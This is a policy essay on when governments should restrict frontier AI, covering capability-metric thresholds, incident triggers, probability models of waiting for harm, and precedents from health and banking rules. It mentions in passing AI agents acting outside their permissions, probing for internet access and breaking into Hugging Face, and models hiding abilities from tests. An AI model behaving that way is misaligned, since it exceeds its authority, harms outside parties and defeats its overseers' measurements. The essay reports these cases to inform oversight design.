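Anthropic went further in its February 2026 rewrite, which weakened the "then" half of its if-then commitment. It would no longer pause for missing safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Painter had pointed out a year earlier that one company's pause may not reduce the risk if equally dangerous models are already available elsewhere. Early proposals for such policies let the developer continue in this case, but required it to tell the authorities that the risk was intolerably high and call for government action. Competitive pressure can weaken a metric trigger even when the measurements are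 right, which suggests that the trigger needs to bind a company's rivals as well.

Anthropic still has a kind of growth trigger, set at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to achieve two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached that point, and it invited METR to check.

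After 11 weeks of work, METR published its estimate on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate in the documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. The estimate rose when METR included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

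Readers can disagree about whether 1.9 crosses a line at 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR also estimated, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the line counts only the part due to AI, a simple calculation gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the improvement. It added that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. As with the 100-day rule, the choice of starting period could determine whether the line is crossed.

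### Would a measurement persuade a sceptic?

In a 2023 study, the Forecasting Research Institute put a version of this question to 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100, and the sceptics gave it about 0.1%. Participants then looked for developments before 2030 that would change their minds.

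One of the strongest candidates was a finding by an evaluation group that an AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said this would raise their estimate from about 0.1% to 1%. A series of escalating AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage would raise it only to about 0.25%. The sceptics may have expected governments to react strongly after so many deaths, which would lower the remaining risk.

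This modestly supports metrics, since a test result moved the sceptics further than a disaster did. The two groups would still have been far apart. The participants were also predicting their own reactions, and few of them could pass a law. But people with low estimates may still support restrictions. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and governments regulate much smaller risks.

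### Making a metric trigger sturdier

One fix is to write the margin of error into the rule, which would at least settle in advance how to treat a model whose interval spans the 16-hour threshold. A cautious legislature could restrict a model when the top of its interval passes 16 hours, and one more worried about false alarms could wait until the bottom does. Every upper bound METR gave for the three models in the table is above 16 hours and every lower bound is below it, so the cautious rule would restrict all three and the lenient rule would restrict none. Neither rule would restrict GPT-5, whose interval is two to eight hours.

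A rule can also require several measures to agree. Suppose three tests each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss, and the rule triggers restrictions when at least two are positive. If the tests' errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 3% and that of a miss to about 10%. But many AI tests share weaknesses, such as relying on tasks that a computer can mark, so their errors will often coincide. Combining different kinds of evidence helps more, but they can disagree widely. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

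Independent testers would remove the developer's control over the score, provided they are really independent. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve what METR published. METR said the review changed none of its conclusions, but warned the public not to treat the work as formal oversight. Anthropic gave METR much deeper access but also cut much more from its findings. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its conclusion. thezvi supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full report even if Anthropic's competitors could not.

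## What is lost by waiting for harm?

A government that waits for a serious incident before restricting AI risks a catastrophe in the meantime. With the illustrative numbers below, the chance that a catastrophe comes before the restriction is about 14%, or 28% if most warnings are too unclear to act on. Waiting can still be the better choice, mainly when the harm would be small or reversible, when officials can act soon after a warning, or when a needless restriction would do serious damage.

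### Growth during the response lag

AI keeps improving between the trigger and the restriction. If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a response lag of L months it grows by a factor of

2^(L/d)

Suppose an incident leads to a restriction 12 months later. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times before the restriction, growing by a factor of 8. If it doubles every 89 days, the fastest of METR's trends, it grows by a factor of about 17.

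| Response lag | Doubling every 196 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 12 months | 3.6 | 8 | 17 |
| 24 months | 13 | 64 | Nearly 300 |

Governments took five months to adopt treaties after Chernobyl. The publication *Transformer* warned of a possible 24-month lag if lawmakers wait until a model crosses a tripwire to start writing a law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws typically take years.

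A time horizon eight times as long doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous, and the doublings may not continue at the same pace. The formula is most useful for setting a threshold. If lawmakers think the danger begins at a time horizon of 64 hours, and their restriction will take a year to come into force, they have to trigger it at 8 hours with a four-month doubling time, or at just under 4 hours with an 89-day doubling time. If the restriction takes only one month, they could wait until 54 hours with a four-month doubling time, so having a law ready in advance allows a higher threshold.

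### A race between warnings and catastrophes

The growth factor doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is during the wait. One way to estimate that is to treat warnings and catastrophes as competitors in a race, under these assumptions:

- Warnings that are clear enough to act on arrive at random, two a year on average.
- Catastrophes arrive at random, one every ten years on average (0.1 a year). A catastrophe here could be one as California's law defines it, with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.
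- Both rates stay constant, and neither kind of event makes the other more or less likely.
- The first clear warning always leads to a restriction, which takes effect exactly one year later and prevents every catastrophe from then on.

Events that arrive in this way form a Poisson process. Insurers use a version in which each event also has a random size. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies that version to losses from AI and describes it as simplistic.

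Two things have to go right for the restriction to come first. A warning has to arrive before any catastrophe does, and because warnings are 20 times as common, the chance of that is 2/2.1, or about 95%. Then a year has to pass without a catastrophe, which has a chance of e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Both happen about 86% of the time, so the chance that a catastrophe comes before the restriction is

1 − (2/2.1) × e^(−0.1) ≈ 14%

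About 5 of those 14 percentage points come from catastrophes that no warning preceded, and the other 9 come from the year of lag.

*Safety Cases* (2024) describes a similar race without the lag. In its example, a developer withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one making a clear and competent attempt at a catastrophe. A catastrophe then happens only if some attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. With the rates above, that leaves only the 5%. A developer might act that quickly, but a government that still has to pass a law can't.

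The July breach and the cases before it showed how unclear a warning can be. If only one warning in five is clear enough to act on, clear warnings arrive at a rate of 0.4 a year, and the average wait for one rises from six months to two and a half years. The chance that a catastrophe comes first is then

1 − (0.4/0.5) × e^(−0.1) ≈ 28%

Now 20 of the 28 points come from catastrophes without a clear warning, and only 8 come from the lag. Halving the lag would cut the 14% to 9%, but the 28% only to 24%. In the second case, better incident reporting and faster investigations would help more than a shorter lag, since making every warning clear would halve the risk.

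The same calculation applies when officials understand a warning but still do nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build artificial general intelligence and concludes that a warning shot alone would not slow it. In the model, a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so the prospect of that harm does not change their decision to race. A competitor that rates its own chances above its rival's might even speed up. According to the paper, a warning shot would work only if it were severe enough to bring in outside measures such as liability. The pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 are some evidence against this, although they were partial and nobody knows how long the companies would have held back if a rival had pulled ahead.

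### How much depends on the assumptions?

The rate of 0.1 catastrophes a year is only an example, and people who have thought hard about the question would choose very different numbers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, which is about 0.003 a year if the risk is spread evenly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario in which AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe over 18 months, with 25% as a lower case. It takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and warns that its numbers are not estimates. As constant rates, 75% and 25% over 18 months come to about 0.92 and 0.19 a year.

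| Catastrophes per year | Basis | Catastrophe comes first, 2 clear warnings a year | Catastrophe comes first, 0.4 clear warnings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Concerned forecasters, existential catastrophe only | 0.4% | 1% |
| 0.1 | Illustration above | 14% | 28% |
| 0.19 | Scenario, lower case | 25% | 44% |
| 0.92 | Scenario, upper case | 73% | 88% |

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to the whole table. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as saying that estimating the probability of such risks is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate it. They have a point about the percentages. But when the catastrophe rate is low, the result is roughly that rate multiplied by the total wait, which is the average time until a clear warning plus the lag. The comparison between clearer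 warnings and faster laws therefore barely depends on the catastrophe rate, which nobody knows.

The assumption of constant rates is one of the model's weaker parts. Suppose the catastrophe rate started at 0.1 per year and grew in step with the time horizon, by a factor of 8 over the year of lag. The chance of a catastrophe during that year would be about 29%, compared with about 10% at a constant rate. There is no evidence that danger grows in exactly that way, and better safeguards would lower the rate.

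Warnings may also concern the wrong danger. The incidents of 2026 mostly involved hacking, and officials might learn very little from a hundred break-ins about whether someone could make a biological virus with a chatbot's help. Clear warnings about biological weapons could be so rare that a government waiting for one would probably see an attack first.

### What does a quiet record prove?

A sceptic could reply that people have used AI widely for years without a catastrophe, so the rate of catastrophe must be low. Computer security has an older version of this argument. An article from USENIX, an association of computing professionals, describes a 2008 talk in which the speaker imagined a member of the public answering predictions of a "Digital Pearl Harbor" with "if it was all that likely it would have happened by now".

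How much a clean record proves can be worked out. If an event has probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that remains reasonably consistent with a clean record is, by the usual convention, the one that would still produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

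p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths. After 100 such operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but a rate just below that would still be alarming for a routine procedure.

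If AI catastrophes follow a Poisson process, the same reasoning gives a highest plausible rate of 3/T a year after T years without one. If there has been no AI catastrophe in the four years since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the record rules out rates above 0.75 a year. It can't rule out a rate of 0.1, because at that rate four years without a catastrophe would happen 67% of the time. Ruling out 0.1 would take 30 years without a catastrophe. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help, because a trillion conversations without a catastrophe are still compatible with three catastrophes in the next trillion.

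Each quiet year should lower people's estimates of the rate, as the sceptic says, but only slightly. Someone who initially thought annual rates of 0.1 and zero equally likely would, after four quiet years, still think there was a 40% chance that the rate was 0.1.

The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, but AI models differ greatly in capability. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it has doubled twelve times in the past four years, and most of the record without a catastrophe comes from systems far weaker than today's. Models with at least half the time horizon of the current best have existed for about four months. Under the rule, four months without a catastrophe rule out only rates above nine a year.

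Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had flown nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Nine safe flights are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight. Engineers had better evidence than the flight record. They knew the rubber seals in the booster rockets stiffened in the cold, and they advised against launching on a freezing morning, but managers overruled them.

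A record can also show no harm because nobody looked for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm, as well as how many patients it followed and for how long. A count of known AI incidents made in August 2026 would have missed the June break-in at the Australian government website.

People mistake the upper limit from the rule of three for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives the example of a new contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 1.8%, twelve times the old rate. But doctors had reason to expect the new agent to resemble the old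 one. Including that expectation gives an estimated risk of about 0.02%, with an upper limit of 0.11%. The record of older AI models can inform risk estimates for new models in the same way, as long as there is good reason to think that the new ones behave similarly.

Assuming the highest plausible false-alarm rate can even make a real alarm look false. One of the three statisticians had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the highest plausible false-alarm rate at 3 in 13,000, which would mean a 1.8% chance that she had the rare disorder. With the statisticians' best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000, the chance was 5.3%. An official facing the first alarm from an AI trigger would have the same problem, and a cautious-sounding assumption about false alarms would make the warning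 easier to dismiss.

### The case for waiting

Early restrictions have drawbacks even when they work as intended. People lose the benefits of the restricted model, which in medicine could include saved lives. If an AI system would bring forward a treatment that saves 10,000 people a year, a suspension that delays the treatment by six months means that 5,000 people die who would have been saved. Uncertainty about the law can also discourage work that nobody meant to restrict. When it seemed that product liability for medical implants might expand, patenting of implants fell by 35%.

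Bad laws are also hard to remove. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that a company can revise a voluntary policy whenever it learns something, while every change to a law means a new political battle. Powers given to an agency are similarly hard to take back.

The predicted harm may not arrive at all. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared that people would use it for spam and fake news. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. (Floods of machine-written text did come a few years later, with better models, so the prediction was arguably premature rather than wrong.)

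Rules written before the evidence is available may also regulate the wrong thing. Most of the laws described earlier use training compute to decide which developers to cover. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model's performance by using more computing power when it answers, which isn't counted toward a training-compute threshold. A lawmaker who had waited a year or two might have chosen a better measure.

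Another argument is that society learns about a technology by using it. If some problems appear only when many people use AI, delaying adoption delays their discovery as well as the harm. This favours faster adoption, particularly if a government can withdraw the product once it finds a problem. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about the risks over time and find that it should adopt the technology gradually. In their model, faster progress is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

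Much therefore depends on whether the knowledge comes from use and whether a government can reverse a release. A company can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

Karnofsky accepts most of the case against premature rules but thinks waiting for firm evidence would be a mistake. Well-grounded answers about the danger may be impossible to get until clearly dangerous systems exist, and mature risk management could take decades to develop. He wants companies to adopt rough safeguards early and revise them often. Meanwhile, governments could require companies to publish their safety practices without dictating the details, or set up expert institutes with limited powers.

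### Evidence-based policy and its critics

Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Their report doesn't recommend which mistake to risk.

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, many of them prominent computer scientists, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that policymakers should commit heavily to addressing a risk only when it meets a high standard of evidence. They called for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, including particular capabilities and harms, to policy responses. The publication Transformer noted that this is very close to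 an if-then commitment.

The article appeared during the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Newsom said that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. Companies decide what to disclose. For example, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and there is no data on harms without a precedent. Companies also pay for much of the research. Five of the seventeen signatories had business affiliations that the article did not list, although a later note acknowledged that some affiliations were missing.

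They also compare calls for more evidence to the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation for decades. The comparison is a good reason to question the motives behind such calls, but it does little to show who is right about AI. Tobacco was already killing huge numbers of smokers while the industry asked for more studies, whereas a mass-casualty attack with AI is still a prediction.

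Casper and colleagues' more useful contribution is to distinguish two types of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules limit how they go about it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. They concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and the United States had only one, a government institute for AI.

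Process rules also have drawbacks. Companies may spend time on paperwork that nobody reads, and industry worries that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would be evidence-based policy working as intended, because the information would have persuaded lawmakers. California and New York have since adopted process rules of this kind.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani's group reserves its high standard of evidence for heavy commitments, and Casper and colleagues allow that such commitments may have to wait. Suspending a model is a substantive restriction, and neither argument settles when to do it. A law that suspends models only after a trigger is met falls somewhere between acting early and waiting, because legislators pass it before the evidence exists but it restricts nobody until the evidence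 appears.

### An expected-cost rule

Waiting and acting early each go wrong in one situation. If the danger is real, a government that waits may suffer the harm before its restriction takes effect. If the danger is absent, a government that acts early has paid for a false alarm. Let

- q be the chance that the danger is real;
- p be the chance that, if it is real, the harm comes before a restriction that waits for a warning;
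- H be the cost of the harm, after whatever people can repair;
- F be the total cost of a false alarm, including the cost of getting rid of the rule afterwards.

Waiting has the lower expected cost when

q × p × H < (1 − q) × F

The rule assumes that an early restriction works immediately and prevents all of the harm. It also assumes that every warning reflects a real danger, and it leaves out what is lost by restricting a system that is dangerous.

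Suppose the danger has a 20% chance of being real, and the harm would cost $100 billion if it happened. With the 14% from the first race, the expected cost of waiting is 0.2 × 0.14 × $100 billion, or $2.8 billion. Restricting now has an 80% chance of being a false alarm, so waiting is better if a false alarm would cost more than $2.8 billion ÷ 0.8, or $3.5 billion.

| Situation | q | p | H | Wait if a false alarm costs more than |
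|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 20% | 14% | $100 billion | $3.5 billion |
| Only one warning in five is clear | 20% | 28% | $100 billion | $7 billion |
| Lag of one month instead of a year | 20% | 5.6% | $100 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Smaller or mostly repairable harm | 20% | 14% | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Danger much less likely | 2% | 14% | $100 billion | $0.3 billion |

Suspending a product that earns $20 billion a year for three months would cost its developer up to $5 billion. If that were also the cost to society, the government should wait in the starting case but act early if only one warning in five is clear. (The social cost could be lower, because many customers would switch to a rival, or higher if hospitals had come to rely on the product.)

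Whether to wait for harm depends partly on how easily the harm and the restriction can be reversed. Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials, so waiting for that sort of incident risks relatively little. Waiting for an epidemic risks more because nobody can undo one. False alarms do less harm when the restriction ends by itself. The provisional orders in the FRONTIER Act would expire after 45 days, so mistakenly issuing one would do far less harm than mistakenly passing a permanent ban.

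The rule is little help with the worst harms. If H is $1,000 trillion, even a one-in-a-million chance of suffering it by waiting has an expected cost of $1 billion, and almost any early restriction looks worthwhile. The answer then depends on exactly how small the probability is, which nobody can measure. In the 2023 forecasting study, the two groups' estimates of existential risk differed by a factor of 200, so both groups could accept this rule and still disagree about whether to wait.

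## How can event and metric triggers be combined?

A law can trigger restrictions when either an incident occurs or a metric crosses a threshold, or it can require both. Accepting either trigger catches more real dangers, while requiring both produces fewer false alarms. Health and financial regulators have used combinations like these for years, with mixed results.

### Diseases that countries always report

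Under the International Health Regulations, officials put a worrying outbreak through a decision chart, reprinted in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Four diseases lead straight to a report: smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS, and human flu of a new subtype. For other outbreaks, officials answer four questions:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
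- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, tested the four questions on 175 past events, such as the appearance of a new germ or of resistance to a drug. One investigator answered the questions using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The questions flagged 44 of the 46 events that had been (96%), but also 80 of the 129 that had not (62%). Edelstein and colleagues considered this a good balance as long as countries reported few events, because missing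 a dangerous outbreak does far more harm than an unnecessary report.

Many false alarms are tolerable because a notification only starts a conversation with the WHO. The WHO's director-general decides separately whether to declare an international emergency. Two yes answers don't oblige a declaration, and the director-general also weighs expert advice and the risk of spread. This discretion leaves room for scientific judgement but also for politics. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) cites an analysis which found that the WHO's emergency committees had applied their criteria inconsistently.

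### What banks have to report

The EU's DORA rules for financial firms combine several measurements of a single event. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) classifies a computer incident as "major" if it affects critical services and also passes at least two thresholds, which cover measures such as the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the cost. A 25-hour outage that passes only the length threshold therefore isn't major.

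A malicious break-in that could cause data loss counts as major by itself, before anyone has measured the damage. A bank in Hugging Face's position would probably have had to report the July breach on that basis, although it could have disputed whether an AI agent trying to pass a test was "malicious".

Firms must also check every month whether smaller incidents together count as one major incident. They do if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the usual criteria. Because the root cause only has to be apparent, the firm doesn't have to finish its investigation first. Under a similar rule for AI developers, with criteria suited to escapes, the attempts by OpenAI's agents to reach the internet in May could have triggered a report at the end of that month, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

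Under the Bank of England's approach, firms set an "impact tolerance" for each important service, the point at which disruption becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for instance, that its payments may fail for at most a day. An AI developer could similarly limit how long an agent may act outside its permissions before someone stops it. Under a one-day limit, the agents that set up the message board on 8 July would have exceeded it on 9 July, two days before the break-in. Someone would still have had to be monitoring the agents to notice, and a developer that sets its own limit may choose a long one.

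### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank's pandemic bonds were meant to make the response to an outbreak automatic. Investors bought the bonds in 2017 and collected interest. If an outbreak met a list of conditions, the investors would lose some of their money, which would go to poor countries as aid. According to Madhav and colleagues, insurance that depends on measured conditions can pay within days or weeks because nobody has to assess the losses first. Ordinary insurance can take months or years.

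For a coronavirus, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), all of these conditions had to hold:

- At least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- There had been at least 250 cases.
- At least 250 people had died in the developing countries that the bank serves.
- More than one country had at least 20 deaths.
- Confirmed cases made up more than 20% of all cases.
- Cases in those developing countries were growing exponentially, as calculated by an outside firm.

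| 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency |
| Late March | The 12 weeks end |
| 31 March | Case growth first meets the condition |
| 16 April | The outside firm completes the report that confirms it |
| 27 April | A committee divides $195.84 million among 64 countries |
| 30 September | All the money has reached them |

The confirmation came 11 weeks after the WHO's declaration, partly because the firm's growth figure for each week also required data from the following week. The 12-week condition would have delayed payment even if everyone had known on the first day how bad the outbreak would become. The bank had promoted the bonds as a way to stop severe outbreaks before they became pandemics (Insurance Journal, 2020), but the conditions required many deaths first. Critics had complained about slow and complicated criteria long before COVID-19,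 according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020).

The bank says that its poorest member countries had only 4,653 cases, or 0.62% of the world's total, when the bonds were triggered. That is a fair reply, since those countries received the money before most of their cases occurred. But the percentage implies a world total of about 750,000, which was the total at the end of March. By the time the firm reported in mid-April, the total had passed two million. Poor countries also had few tests, so their real share was probably higher.

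The bonds failed more clearly with Ebola. An outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,000 people, but the bonds paid nothing because almost all of the deaths were in one country. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that the bank had a separate "cash window" for outbreaks that missed the strict criteria. A committee could release that money at its discretion, and the window paid $61.4 million for this outbreak and an earlier one.

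Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the pandemic bond scheme "an embarrassing mistake", according to *The devil's in the detail*. Each condition was reasonable on its own, but requiring all of them made the bonds slow to pay out, and they could pay nothing if an outbreak failed just one. Strict conditions cost less because investors charged more to cover looser ones. An AI law could go wrong in a similar way if companies kept demanding more conditions in exchange for accepting a shutdown power.

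### Either trigger, or both?

Made-up numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a metric trigger catches 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 20% of harmless ones, while an incident trigger catches 50% and gives a false alarm for 5%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so an error by one trigger doesn't make an error by the other more or less likely.

If either trigger is enough to restrict a model, a dangerous model goes unrestricted only when both triggers miss it. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the rule catches 90% of dangerous models. A harmless model goes unrestricted only when neither trigger gives a false alarm. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%, so the rule restricts 24% of harmless models. If the rule needs both triggers, it catches 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, of dangerous models and restricts 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%, of harmless ones.

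The last two columns apply these rates to 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangers caught | False alarms | Dangerous models restricted | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric only | 80% | 20% | 16 | 16 |
| Incident only | 50% | 5% | 10 | 4 |
| Either | 90% | 24% | 18 | 19 |
| Both | 40% | 1% | 8 | 1 |

Under the "either" rule, about half of the restricted models are harmless. That would be acceptable if the restriction were an extra round of testing, but very damaging if it were a ban. The "both" rule almost never restricts a harmless model, but it leaves 12 of the 20 dangerous ones unrestricted.

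The two triggers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that recognises a test and hides its abilities may also hide a break-in from the people monitoring it. If the incident trigger misses all of the 20% of dangerous models that the metric misses, the "either" rule catches 80%, no more than the metric alone. If it catches all of them, the "either" rule catches every dangerous model. Without knowing how the errors are related, a legislator can say only that the "either" rule catches between 80% and 100% of dangerous models and the "both" rule between 30% and 50%.

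The triggers can also interfere with each other. If a high score leads a developer to add safeguards, the model should cause fewer incidents. A rule that needs both a high score and an incident would then fire less often, even though the model would be just as dangerous if someone stole it and removed the safeguards.

A rule that requires either trigger takes effect at the earlier signal, while a rule that requires both takes effect at the later one. Since a model's score usually comes before its first serious incident, requiring both means waiting for harm.

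### Cheap duties for scores, costly ones for incidents

Rules could combine both triggers by attaching different consequences to each. A high score could require outside testing, better security and complete records of what a model's agents do. A confirmed break-in by that model could then lead to a suspension.

The score produces more false alarms, but each imposes a relatively small burden. The duties it triggers would also help if a model later broke into someone's system, because investigators would already have the model's records and the regulator would know whom to call. In the Hugging Face breach, it was unclear at first whom to call.

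This design has two weak points. First, a developer may run its most dangerous agents internally, so the lighter duties have to cover models in internal use. Second, and more seriously, the first incident may be a catastrophe. Legislators could address this by listing a few capabilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pandemic virus, that trigger suspension without an incident, much as a single case of smallpox must be notified without further assessment.

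An incident can also come first and trigger a measurement. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, the government could order a new assessment of a very large developer after an incident. A minor break-in would lead to a few weeks of testing, and the result would help officials decide whether to take further action. This works best when the incident does little damage and the tests can still distinguish between models.

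### Counting near misses

Near misses could also count as incidents. They are more common than harmful events and often have the same causes, so they give a regulator more cases to learn from than waiting for harm would. Aviation authorities investigate near misses to prevent accidents, not to punish anyone. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required developers to report near misses as of April 2026.

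A near miss needs a narrow definition, or developers would report every odd transcript. The EU's financial rules offer a model in their definition of a significant cyber threat. The threat must be capable of affecting important functions, likely to materialise, and serious enough that it could meet the main criteria for a major incident if it did. A comparable AI rule might cover an agent that obtained working credentials for an outside company's servers, even if someone stopped it before it logged in. It would not cover an agent that only wrote that it wanted credentials.

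Financial firms may report such threats voluntarily, but they must report major incidents. AI developers have less reason to report voluntarily. A country that reports an outbreak may receive money or medical help, but a developer that reports a near miss may have to withdraw a product. If every near miss led to a suspension, developers would have a strong incentive to describe near misses as routine bugs.

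The no-blame principle is only a partial answer because it protects people from punishment but still lets regulators restrict the machine. Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes less than five months apart, regardless of what any pilot or engineer had reported. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to fine a company over the contents of its near-miss reports but keep the power to restrict the model. This would encourage honest reports from employees more than from executives, who would still risk losing a product.

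### Using the rate of incidents

The rate of incidents can serve as a metric, with a restriction if it rises beyond a set tolerance, because a sudden increase in near misses could be important even when a single one may mean little. For harms that never stop completely, such as the psychological harm from chatbots, Gomez and colleagues propose that developers agree on categories of harm and then monitor them continuously. Tolerances would be set only after that monitoring had begun. A sharp spike, a sustained increase or a set level in one category could trigger a report.

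Gomez and colleagues cite Basel II, a set of international banking rules, as a precedent for this order, since banks had to agree on categories of loss before they could monitor tolerances. They also warn that too few AI incidents have been recorded so far for a reliable baseline.

Increases in incident rates are harder to detect when incidents are rare. If incidents occur independently at a steady average of ten a month, chance alone will produce 17 or more in about 3% of months. A threshold of 17 would therefore detect a large increase without too many false alarms. With an average of one a month, the threshold would have to be four to keep false alarms about as rare, so the rate could double or triple and often go unnoticed. With an average of 100, a threshold of about 120 would be enough. Even with a 3% chance each month, 12 monthly checks would give at least one false alarm in about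 28% of years. Requiring two high months in a row would nearly eliminate false alarms but delay the response by a month.

Those calculations assume that the number of recorded incidents follows the number that happen. In practice,

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that someone finds and reports

If 100 incidents happen each month and the share that gets recorded rises from 10% to 30%, the recorded number goes from 10 to 30, far above a tolerance of 17, while the danger stays the same. The searches of old records that followed the Hugging Face breach could have caused this kind of false alarm.

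The totals depend heavily on who is counting. Finke cites a database that recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025, while Dempsey's figure for the leading developers is in the tens of thousands. Disease records have a similar bias. Of the 175 events that Edelstein and colleagues studied, 126 came from the Americas and Europe and only eight from the WHO's African region, partly because richer countries have better surveillance. A trigger based on those totals would have fired more readily in regions with better surveillance.

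A false alarm is arguably less harmful than a missed incident. If incident reports trigger restrictions, a company can lower its count by searching less for incidents. Actual incidents could double while the recorded total stayed the same, and the company with the worst monitoring would look the safest.

The best remedy is to keep the amount of searching fixed. An outside auditor could examine 10,000 randomly chosen agent runs each month, using the same method, and count how many involved unauthorised access. This count wouldn't rise just because a journalist had uncovered an old break-in. A developer might still dilute the sample with short, harmless runs, so the auditor would need to sample risky tasks separately. Such audits would work for break-ins and other behaviour that leaves records, but not for a virus built with a downloaded model.

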